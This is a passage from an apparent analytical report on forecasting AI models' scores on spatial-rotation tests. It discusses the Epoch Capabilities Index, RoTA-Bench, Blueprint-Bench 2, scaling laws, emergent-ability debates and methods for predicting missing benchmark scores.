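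Most changes in procedure have smaller effects. Cai and colleagues ran the benchmark with its own prompt and with a standard prompt they wrote for all their tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42.7% with the first and about 47.6% with the second, while GPT-5 got about 51% with both. A forecaster can expect careful testers' scores to differ by a few points, and occasionally by enough to make the forecast meaningless.

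### What a forecast has to fix in advance

Suppose a forecaster had given a 70% chance that GPT-5.6 would answer at least 24 of the 30 Purdue questions correctly. With the structured prompt, that result would have occurred on the pictures with axes but not on the plain ones.

If the forecast doesn't name a protocol, the forecaster has to guess which one the tester will choose. The probability is then an average over the possible protocols $p$:

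$$P(\text{at least 24}) = \sum_p P(p) \times P(\text{at least 24} \mid p)$$

For example, if there is a 20% chance that the tester will use both axes and a structured prompt, and the model will pass only under those conditions, the right forecast is a 20% chance of passing, which is a prediction about what the tester will do.

A forecast has to identify the exact picture files, including any added marks and which drawings have them. It also needs the full prompt, any worked examples, the model version and the reasoning setting. It should specify which tools the model may use and whether it has internet access. The marking rules have to cover the order of the options, the token limit, unfinished answers and the number of runs.

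A usable forecasting target for the Purdue test might be a model's average score over three runs, with the original 30 pictures, the test's printed instructions as the prompt, shuffled answer options, and no tools or internet access. The tester would set a token limit beforehand and report how many answers exceeded it. GPT-6 Astra would be an obvious model to try. Monjoree and Yan found its reasoning inaccurate, but they gave it only one sample question, which is very little to base a forecast on.

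Some forecasters will want to predict the best score anyone can get from a model, since that is closer to what it is capable of. Their forecasts have to limit how many prompts the tester may try, and the tester should choose among them on separate practice questions. Otherwise luck will inflate the score. Guessing at random gets an average of 6 right out of 30 on the Purdue test, but the best of ten such runs will reach 9 or more about three times out of four.

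## Do rotation scores rise with general capability?

Companies publish many scores when they release a model, but rarely any for rotation puzzles. A forecaster therefore needs to know how well a model's scores in mathematics, coding and science predict its ability to rotate objects. So far, more capable models have mostly done better on spatial tests, but general capability has been a poor predictor of how high they score or how close they come to human scores.

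### How Epoch AI builds its index

A general capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Models take different tests, so their plain averages aren't comparable. Old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models, and new ones are often too hard to separate old models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this problem by linking benchmarks together. Its method can still place two models with no test in common on one scale if each shares some tests with a third model.

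The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses a method from education, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{expected score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability (its ECI), and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly the score rises as ability increases.

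Epoch's own example compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

On a steep benchmark, steady progress in ability can look like a sudden jump in the score.

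Epoch estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the observed scores. The calculation doesn't use a model's developer, release date or training compute. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives ECIs of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

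### What a leftover error means

The leftover error is the actual score minus the expected one. A model with an ECI of 150 should get 72% on ARC-AGI, so if it gets 50%, its leftover error is −22 percentage points.

Some of this error is noise. Epoch gives each benchmark its own amount of scatter, which is greatest when the expected score is 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. If scores typically differ from predictions by 10 points at an expected score of 50%, they should differ by about 9 points at 72% and 6 points at 90%. An error of −22 points would then be more than twice the usual size.

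When the prediction errors for a model have the same sign on several related tests, they probably reflect a real strength or weakness. This is the "fit" term in the formula for a new task's score. Epoch AI measures it for a few fields by calculating separate indexes. According to Epoch AI, a model with a mathematics index of 170 does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170. Lee reports that Astra has an index of 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167 despite its lower general score.

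A leftover error can also come from training aimed at one benchmark, which raises that score without making the model more able in general.

Because all the slopes in the formula are positive, the model with the higher ECI always has the higher expected score on every benchmark. The formula can represent a rotation test as hard, but it can't represent a model that is better than another at everything except rotation. Any such weakness ends up in the leftover error, which is unknown until the model takes the test.

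### Is one number enough?

Benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared the rankings from 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had correlations with individual benchmarks ranging from 0.46 to 0.96, so it tracks some much less closely than others, even though it is calculated partly from their scores.

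Some of this agreement reflects the passage of time. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, even if the tests measure unrelated skills. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates tend to have higher correlations for this reason. A forecaster comparing two models from the same month should expect less agreement.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) estimated how much of general capability is associated with release date. The data came from a July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and the main analysis covered 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. One model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations. Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores rise and fall together.

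The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. A curve based only on release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every score, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The sample was too small to estimate this drop precisely, and the 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

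The usual statistical rule for deciding how many factors to keep selected only one. Zhu also tested prediction directly, by hiding one benchmark and predicting its scores from the other 11. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors raised this to 81% and cut the typical error by about 9%. The three factors improved predictions with linear methods, which were the most accurate, but worsened them with methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, but probably misses a little information that would help a forecaster.

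The number of factors researchers find depends partly on the rule they use to count them. Zhu cites Burnell and colleagues (2023), who found three factors across 29 models, and Maimon and colleagues (2026), who found eight across 60.

These results are only weak evidence about rotation, because all 12 of Zhu's benchmarks use text. The leaderboard had one test with pictures, MMMU-Pro, but Zhu left it out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. A picture test could have a much larger leftover error than any of the 12 text benchmarks.

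Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* includes visual tests. It computes weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for as much of the variation in scores as possible. The first sum gives positive weight to all the main benchmarks and accounts for about half of the variation. The second is barely distinguishable from noise. It gives positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or plays a long game, and negative weight to two visual tests, VPCT and VideoMME, and to the hardest level of FrontierMath.

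The highest scorers on this second dimension were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, while GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o scored lowest. This means Claude models of that period were better at working as agents, and worse at vision, than expected from their general capability.

The post offers two explanations for why one dimension dominates. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and scores rise together only because developers work on many skills at once. The post treats Claude's uneven profile as weak evidence for the contingent world.

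Scores on popular benchmarks would look much the same in both worlds, but a skill that developers had ignored would improve anyway in the deep world and stay low in the contingent one. The post suggests finding an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark and checking whether its scores rise with general capability. A new rotation test is a reasonable candidate, although outsiders can't be sure what a developer has trained a model to do.

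### Floor plans and furniture

Scores on some spatial tests have risen quickly along with general capability. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, a model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of its interior. It does this for 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes from one to the next. Scores range from 0 for a random plan to 1 for a perfect one.

GPT-5.5, one of the leaders when the test came out, scores 0.362. By late October, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 0.586, the same as the human score. The record has risen almost linearly, by about 0.04 a month. The three models whose ECIs Lee gives also score in the same order as their ECIs, with Astra at 0.497, Fable 5.1 at 0.419 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.336.

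There are exceptions, even within one company's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.145, well below the 0.245 of Opus 4.7.

The tie with people is less impressive than it sounds. The people drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments, and their score of 0.586 is a long way from perfect. Andon Labs also gives most of the marks for working out how rooms connect. Half of the score is the Jaccard similarity between the connections in the real apartment, $A$, and those in the drawn plan, $B$:

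$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If an apartment has six connections and the plan shows six, of which five are correct, there are seven different connections in total, so the similarity is 5/7, or 71%. The number of doors in each room counts for another 20%, and orientation for only 5%.

Blueprint-Bench 2 also doesn't deduct marks for rotating or reflecting the whole plan, so a perfect mirror image of an apartment gets full marks. A model could therefore match people on this benchmark and still fail Shepard and Metzler's puzzles, which depend on spotting mirror images.

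Scores rose even more steeply on Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test. The best model scored 28% in November 2025 and 80% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra took the lead, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). The test uses 60 photographs of deliberately misassembled IKEA furniture, according to DoNews' Chinese news brief *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*. The model compares each photograph with the instructions and identifies the mistake. Astra typically took about three minutes.

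The rise is too large to be due to luck. If each model answered once per photograph, the 95% intervals are about 18% to 41% for the older score and 68% to 88% for Astra's.

The test partly resembles a rotation puzzle, since the solver has to match a flat drawing to a solid object. But a model can find many mistakes by checking parts one at a time. gen-ai.news gives the examples of a bracket that faces the wrong way and a panel fitted out of sequence. A model could describe either mistake without imagining the furniture from another side. The two reports give no human score, so they can't show whether Astra performs as well as people.

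### RoTA-Bench: turning an object until its outline matches

*RoTA-Bench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) produced very different results. It gave models and people a target silhouette and an object in the wrong orientation. The solver turns the object step by step until the object's silhouette matches the target. Each turn is around one of three axes, in either direction, by 1, 5, 10 or 30 degrees, which makes 24 possible turns. After every turn, the solver sees the new silhouette and a shaded picture that shows depth.

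The match depends on how much the current silhouette $I$ overlaps the target $T$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|I \cap T|}{|I \cup T|}$$

IoU, or "intersection over union", is the Jaccard similarity calculated on areas instead of connections. The solver succeeds when IoU reaches 0.90. It fails if it gives up, makes 48 decisions without success, or goes too long without improving its best match.

A program made the objects by giving thickness to flat icons, such as a T-shirt. Each object looks just like its icon from the front, but its shape from other angles should be unfamiliar even to a model that has seen the icon. The program then scrambled each object with 6 to 16 random 30-degree turns. Undoing those turns in reverse order always solves the puzzle. Ma and colleagues wanted a task that is hard to put into words, so that a model couldn't easily replace looking with symbols the way Astra did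 in ARC Prize's games.

Twenty undergraduates each did 20 of the 100 test tasks, so people attempted every task four times. All 400 attempts succeeded, in an average of 16 turns. The table shows how some of the models compared and breaks down their turns into direction and angle.

| Solver | Tasks solved | Turns in a helpful direction | Best angle, when the direction was helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
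| People | 100% | 83.9% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10% | 55.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10% | 61.9% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 53.3% | 65.7% |
| Random turns | 0% | 53.8% | 23.5% |

Training for spatial tasks didn't guarantee a better result. SpatioLM, a model built for spatial understanding, chose the same 10-degree turn for 91% of its moves and solved none of the tasks. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in an agent framework, software that organises a model's reasoning and actions, didn't help either. It solved 16% of the tasks in one framework and 2% in another.

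#### Two programs that look one turn ahead

Ma and colleagues also tested two simple "greedy" programs. Before each move, the programs use the simulator to check the result of all 24 turns, then take the one that looks best, without planning further ahead.

One program picks the turn that makes the silhouettes overlap most. It solved 39% of the tasks, more than twice as many as any model, but it often got stuck because the overlap sometimes has to decrease before it can increase. For example, an object that faces backwards may have an outline close to the target's, and most small turns would reduce the overlap.

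The other program picks the turn that brings the object closest to the correct orientation. It solved every task in an average of 8.3 turns, about half as many as people took. So the tasks don't require planning. A solver who can tell at each step which turn brings the object nearer to the correct orientation will always succeed, and the models' low scores mean they usually can't.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the programs have the exact result of every turn before choosing, while a model has to predict it, though people have to do the same.

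#### Which way to turn, and how far

Ma and colleagues call a direction effective if turning the object that way by at least one of the four angles would bring it closer to the correct orientation. Random turns go in an effective direction 53.8% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's turns did so 58.8% of the time, about a sixth of the way from the random rate to the human rate.

Models are much better at choosing how far to turn than which direction to turn. When its direction was effective, Sol picked the best available angle 61.8% of the time, about four-fifths of the way from random to human performance. The gap between the two skills is wider for Astra, which got 7% of the way from random to human performance on direction and 91% on angle. Claude Opus 5 chose angles almost as well as Astra but directions no better than chance, which helps explain why it solved no puzzles.

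A solver can choose a sensible angle without understanding the object, by making large turns while the silhouettes look different and small ones when they nearly match. Sol seems to do something like this. The size of its turns had a correlation of −0.54 with how much the silhouettes overlapped, but only 0.37 with how far the object was from the correct orientation. For people, the correlations were −0.70 and 0.75, so they took both into account.

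Sol and the human participants passed through 211 identical positions. From those positions, people's next turn brought the object closer to the correct orientation 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Sol. People were more willing to accept a worse overlap to get a better orientation. Sol more often improved the overlap while making the orientation worse (19% of turns, against 11% for people).

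The models had seen enough of the objects. Sol viewed an average of 80% of an object's surface over a whole task, compared with 83% for people. Hayashi and Hirata found a similar weakness in GPT-5.2, which usually couldn't identify which way an object had just moved.

Memory affected how far Sol turned an object but had little effect on which way. When Ma and colleagues removed the record of earlier views and moves in a trial on 30 tasks, Sol chose 30-degree turns 97% of the time, up from 63%, and solved none of the tasks, down from five. The share of helpful directions hardly changed, falling from 56.5% to 54.9%. Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved more of its reasoning, but better memory alone is unlikely to produce a similar gain on RoTA-Bench if the main problem is direction.

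#### Is the newer model worse?

Astra solved 10 of 100 tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17, but this doesn't establish that Astra is worse. If both models had a true success rate of 13.5%, their scores would still differ by seven or more tasks about 18% of the time. That calculation treats the two sets of results as independent, but both models attempted the same tasks, so a list of which ones each solved would allow a more precise comparison.

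One can also ask whether the result fits the general index, which predicts that Astra should do better. Astra's ECI is four points higher than Sol's. Nobody has estimated RoTA-Bench's slope, but the two slopes in Epoch's example give a plausible range. An ability gain of four points multiplies the odds of success by $e^{4\alpha}$. Sol's odds were 17 to 83, so the prediction for Astra is

$$\frac{17}{83} \times e^{4 \times 0.08} \approx 0.28 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{17}{83} \times e^{4 \times 0.21} \approx 0.47$$

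These odds correspond to success rates of 22% and 32%, both well above Astra's 10%. Sol's 17% is uncertain too, but even with the shallower slope, chance variation in the two scores would produce a shortfall this large only a few times in a hundred. There is too little data to show that Astra got worse, but there is fairly good evidence that it didn't improve as much as its general capability would suggest, at least with Ma and colleagues' setup.

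### The same ranking, at very different levels

Seven models have taken both RoTA-Bench and Blueprint-Bench 2.

| Model | Blueprint-Bench 2 (people: 0.586) | RoTA-Bench (people: 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.336 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.312 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.308 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.304 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.249 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.226 | 4% |

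The two tests rank the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.82. That is higher than the typical 0.73 that Epoch found between benchmarks, but with only seven models it could easily be misleading. The three versions of GPT-5.6 rank in the same order on both tests. The two Claude models do worse on RoTA-Bench than expected from their floor-plan scores, which resembles the visual weakness that Epoch saw in earlier versions of Claude. The newest versions may not have that weakness, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.512 on floor plans, slightly above Astra.

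The score levels, however, differ greatly between the two tests. Astra gets 85% of the human score on one and 10% on the other. From the Blueprint-Bench 2 results, someone could have made a decent guess at which models would do best on RoTA-Bench, but could not have predicted that the best would solve only 17% of the tasks.

A single ability scale also fits people poorly. The undergraduates beat every model on RoTA-Bench, so the formula would have to give them a higher ability than any model. It would then predict that they beat the same models at advanced mathematics, which most of the undergraduates surely wouldn't.

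### Has the human lead gone?

In September 2026, Boris Power of OpenAI said that humans no longer led models in spatial reasoning. The best public evidence for this is from Epoch's furniture test and ARC-AGI-3, where Astra, OpenAI's leading model when Power spoke, finished most levels in fewer moves than a typical person. Blueprint-Bench 2 supports the claim only partly, because Gemini 4 Carbon has matched people there but Astra still scores below them.

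The opposing evidence comes from tests that require judging how a solid object is oriented. On RoTA-Bench, released the month after Power's statement, people succeeded every time and Astra succeeded one time in ten. People were also far ahead on Spatial-IQ's rotation items when solvers chose from pictures, though the best model there, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from early 2026.

These results can all be correct, because the tests on which models do well are the ones that a solver can break into separate facts. A floor plan is largely a list of which rooms connect, and a game state is a list of positions and rules. Maze Bench, a 2026 test by Pappas and Pappas in which the player explores a labyrinth and pushes boxes, probably belongs with them, even though it is three-dimensional. Ma and colleagues point out that its objects always stay lined up with a grid and never rotate, so the difficulty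 lies in finding a path. A forecaster would therefore learn little about rotation from a high score on it.

In 2025, Cai and colleagues evaluated models on several spatial benchmarks and found that GPT-5 was near the human level on some spatial abilities and far below it on others. Forecasters therefore have to specify which spatial ability they are predicting.

Ma and colleagues didn't test Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 5.5, the three models that lead on floor plans. If those models also do far better than Sol on RoTA-Bench, rotation may be a hard skill that improves late. If Gemini 4 Carbon still solves only 10 or 20 tasks in 100 despite matching people on floor plans, that would favour the contingent view that scores rise only after developers work specifically on rotation.

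## Can a score be extrapolated from training compute or from other benchmarks?

A forecaster may have no rotation scores for a model but know roughly how much compute was used to train it, or how it scored on other tests. Researchers have built methods for predicting a score from either. These methods often work well on tasks that many models have already attempted, but scores on a new rotation test are harder to predict.

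### From compute to loss

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a text and measure its errors with the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 1.39 if the model gave that token a 25% chance, and about 0.69 if it gave it a 50% chance.

The average loss over a large body of text falls smoothly as training compute increases. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common formula for this power law:

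$$L(C) = \frac{c}{C^{\gamma}} + h$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and $h$ is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. The constants $c$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the curve to small models. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, so training one with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$. If $\gamma$ were 0.05, ten times as much compute would remove about 11% of the loss above $h$.

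Predicting loss from training compute is the reliable step in forecasting a score. A developer can train several small models, fit a curve of loss against compute, and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that loss stays predictable even for models trained on more data than is efficient for their size. But the fitted constants hold only for one family of models with one training recipe. Outsiders can seldom use the curve for frontier models, because companies rarely publish their training compute.

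### From loss to a task score

The next step is to convert the loss into a test score, usually with an S-shaped curve. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, use this one:

$$\text{accuracy} = g + \frac{1-g}{1 + e^{-a(x-b)}}$$

Here $x$ is a measure of capability calculated from the loss, $g$ is the chance level, $b$ is the midpoint of the curve and $a$ is its steepness. On the Purdue test, where $g$ is 20%, a model at the midpoint would score 60%. A model far below the midpoint and a somewhat better one would both score about 20%, so their scores would not indicate the coming rise.

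The link between loss and task scores is much weaker. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. The 2024 study of over-trained models did find a predictable relationship between loss and the average score over many tasks, but it left individual tasks to future work. Averaging hides the irregularities of single tasks, so this result doesn't show that the score on a rotation test can be predicted.

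Training data is one reason scores are hard to extrapolate from compute. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models with the same design on the same data sources, mixed in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on a test of common sense and a test of reasoning. The researchers also found open models with the same loss but different scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, describes a 2025 result in which loss did track capability, even across different model designs, as long as the training data stayed the same.

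Ge and colleagues try to make loss a better predictor of benchmark scores by giving more weight to the tokens that matter most for a particular skill. They tested this on six text benchmarks with more than 50 open models and report mean squared errors of around 0.001, or a typical miss of about 3 percentage points. But they needed many models' scores on the target task to learn the weights. It's also unclear how well a loss calculated on text can predict scores on puzzles about rotating objects in pictures.

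### Why the wrong options matter

Most rotation tests are multiple choice, which adds a further problem. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how the loss on a question is converted into a mark. The loss gives the probability of the right answer among everything the model could write. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options gives the right answer's share. The model gets the mark if that share is larger than any other option's.

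Schaeffer and colleagues ran five families of models on 12 text benchmarks and checked how closely several measures of performance followed training compute. On a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high when the measure was the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options. Converting these shares into scores weakened the relationship further.

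Even a perfect forecast of the probability a model gives the correct answer may not be enough to predict whether it will get a multiple-choice question right, because that also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options. If the correct answer to a four-option question gets 40%, the model is right when the other three get 20% each, but wrong when one of them gets 60%.

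Rotation tests should be especially prone to this, because their wrong options look similar to the right one. A model might start by giving each of five options a probability of 20%. With more training, it learns to recognise the object's shape but not to tell it from its mirror image. It might then give 44% to the right option, 46% to the mirror image and 10% to the other three combined. The probability of the right answer has more than doubled, but the model would choose the mirror image and get the question wrong. If it then got slightly better at telling mirror images apart, it would get the question right.

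Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because gains and losses in the probabilities of wrong options don't cancel out. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with a Brier score for the model's option probabilities doesn't remove it either, because that score also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but these probabilities varied by several orders of magnitude.

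The models tested had at most 13 billion parameters and didn't reason in writing before answering, so the percentages may not apply to current models. But a model that reasons first still has to reject the mirror image.

### When every step has to be right

A sudden rise can also come from a task with several steps. A solver might need six for a Purdue item: read the example object before its turn, read it afterwards, name the turn, read the second object, apply the turn to it and find the matching option. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the errors are independent and one mistake spoils the answer, the chance of success is

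$$P(\text{correct}) = p^6$$

| Success on each step | All six steps right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 94% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 50% to 70% adds only 10 points to the score, while raising it from 70% to 95% adds 62. Steady improvement at every step would therefore look like a sudden new ability.

Early progress is even harder to see on a short test. On 30 items, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 60% would increase the expected number of right answers from about 0.5 to 1.4, not counting lucky guesses. Testing the steps separately would show the improvement much sooner.

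Real errors are rarely independent. If a model makes all its mistakes on the same difficult items, 80% success on each step could produce a score as high as 80%. A model that checks its work can also recover from a mistake. Both effects would make scores rise less steeply than in the table.

### Are sudden jumps real?

Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, when Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. The following year, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers measured performance. All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden, as in the six-step example. Other researchers attributed the jumps to test sets too small to detect low success rates.

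Later studies complicate this explanation. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that task scores become predictable only after the loss falls below a threshold, which would make forecasting from small models impossible for some tasks. Schaeffer's own 2024 study found that a smoother measure was not enough to make multiple-choice results predictable. *Small-Scale Experiments* likewise concludes that better measures reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it, and notes that scores on some tasks fall with scale, or fall and then rise.

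Another explanation, from Ruan and colleagues, is that earlier studies had too few models. With only five models spread over a huge range of compute, a steep but smooth curve looks like a break. When they plotted dozens of models on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, they saw smooth S-shaped curves.

The two sides can both be partly right, since the underlying skill may improve smoothly while the score jumps. Even when the curve is smooth, a good forecast requires knowing both its shape and where the model lies on it. If a benchmark's curve is as steep as ARC-AGI's in Epoch AI's general index, misjudging a model's ability by 4 points near the middle of the curve changes the predicted score by about 20 percentage points.

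### Forecasting from simpler benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues' method, observational scaling, predicts a model's performance from its scores on standard benchmarks instead of its training compute. Researchers can therefore compare models from different companies and include closed models whose compute is secret.

They collected scores for 77 models from 21 families on text benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They then calculated weighted sums of the scores, much as Epoch AI later did. Three sums accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. If $S_m$ is the list of these three numbers for model $m$, the predicted score on a harder task is

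$$\text{accuracy}_m \approx \sigma(\beta \cdot S_m + \alpha)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights $\beta$ and the constant $\alpha$ come from models that have already attempted the task. Within a family, each number in $S_m$ rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.

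To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They used four supposedly emergent tasks: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions were much more accurate than those from compute or model size, even when the weaker models had scored only slightly above chance. They published their formulas in May 2024, and that September the formulas still worked well on 20 newer models.

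The method also predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of tasks for AI agents, using only results from models that had done much worse. Programming scores strongly influenced those predictions.

The method's accuracy on a new rotation test may depend partly on having a predictor that closely resembles it. For the arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues removed a mathematics benchmark from the predictors because it might have made the forecast too easy. They also always had weaker models' scores on the target task. A forecaster would first have to collect these scores for the rotation test.

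Fitting a curve doesn't always require many models. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models worked nearly as well as all 47. Those 12 are text models, so a forecaster of rotation scores would need a similar set that accepts images. There would be no curve to fit if all the models in that set were guessing, as the smaller InternVL3 models apparently did on SpinBench.

### Filling in a table of scores

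Another approach is to predict the missing scores in a table of models and tasks. Online shops use similar methods to predict how a customer would rate a film from other customers' ratings. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) defines a version in which the forecaster has none of the model's answers to the target task and relies on the model's results on other tasks and on other models' results on the target task.

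Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks from public sources. Only 23.3% of its cells contained a score. Their method, BenchPress, first stretches the scores near 0% and 100%, where models bunch together, and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts the score $x_{mb}$ of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_b - \bar{x}) + u_m \cdot v_b$$

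The first term is the average of all known scores. The next two adjust for the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. The last term estimates how well the model suits the benchmark, using two numbers for the model ($u_m$) and two for the benchmark ($v_b$). The program finds the numbers that best reproduce the known scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid half of each model's scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. That is close to the uncertainty in the scores themselves, since they note that changing the harness can move a score by more than 5 points.

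A more realistic test with 27 models used only scores from models released earlier and a few of the new model's own. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the error in predicting unknown scores, because the calculation counts each revealed score as a perfect prediction. If a model has 30 scores and ten are revealed, a third of the errors are automatically zero.

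#### Tables for vision-language tasks

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, did the same for models that accept pictures. They tested 108 models on 176 datasets, hid some of the scores, and predicted them with a similar method. The method also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, so testers can first run the pairs of model and dataset with the least certain predictions.

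| Study | What the researchers hid | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 20% of the table | 7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 90% of the table | 16 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Half of each model's scores | 4.6 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | All but one score of a new model | 9.2 |

The errors from the two studies aren't directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues report root-mean-square errors for accuracy, which give extra weight to large misses, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos report median errors, which don't depend on how large the worst misses are.

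Zhao and colleagues then added seven newer models and four newer benchmarks. With 20% of a new model's scores known, the basic method did slightly worse than combining averages. With half known, its error was 15% smaller than the averages' error. Adding facts about each model, such as its size, family and vision encoder, made the error 27% smaller.

Most models did badly on the new benchmarks, so their scores were close together. Prediction errors were only about 3 points, but using the averages as predictions was almost as accurate.

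Information about the datasets improved predictions much less than information about the models. When Zhao and colleagues summarised each dataset from a short description or from its pictures and questions, predictions improved only marginally. They say the method is difficult to apply to a model or dataset with no scores.

The table can include different testing conditions if each has its own row. Zhao and colleagues did this for a small model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, varying the prompts, adding noise to the pictures and changing how the model generated answers. When they hid 20% of the scores, the prediction errors were about 4 to 7 points. This method requires other scores from the same conditions, and it would have been little help in predicting GPT-5.6's jump to 100% on the Purdue test.

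#### Do newer methods do better?

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses a simple linear model that needs only the benchmarks' averages and correlations. Completing the table with a more complicated method like BenchPress was not significantly better, and a neural network trained in advance to fill in tables was far worse.

A newer network of that kind, MatrixFormer, shows more promise. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tested it on new models with one to 15 known scores. In one case, a new model scored 15 standard deviations above the average of the only two earlier scores on a task. A competing method's error rose to 1.41 on a standardised scale, while MatrixFormer's was 0.72. A forecaster could have the same problem with a rotation test that only two weak models had attempted.

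#### What makes a score predictable?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested which parts of the table of scores BenchPress depends on. Its predictions got worse when they removed other models' scores on the target benchmark or benchmarks whose scores closely tracked it. The predictions also got worse when the table had no models similar to the target model or contained only old models.

Removing every benchmark on the same topic as the target made no detectable difference to the predictions. A benchmark helps if models' scores on it rise and fall with their scores on the target, whatever its subject. For a new test, nobody can calculate those correlations until some models have taken it, and calling the test "spatial" doesn't show which benchmarks it will resemble.

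### What happens when models outgrow the data?

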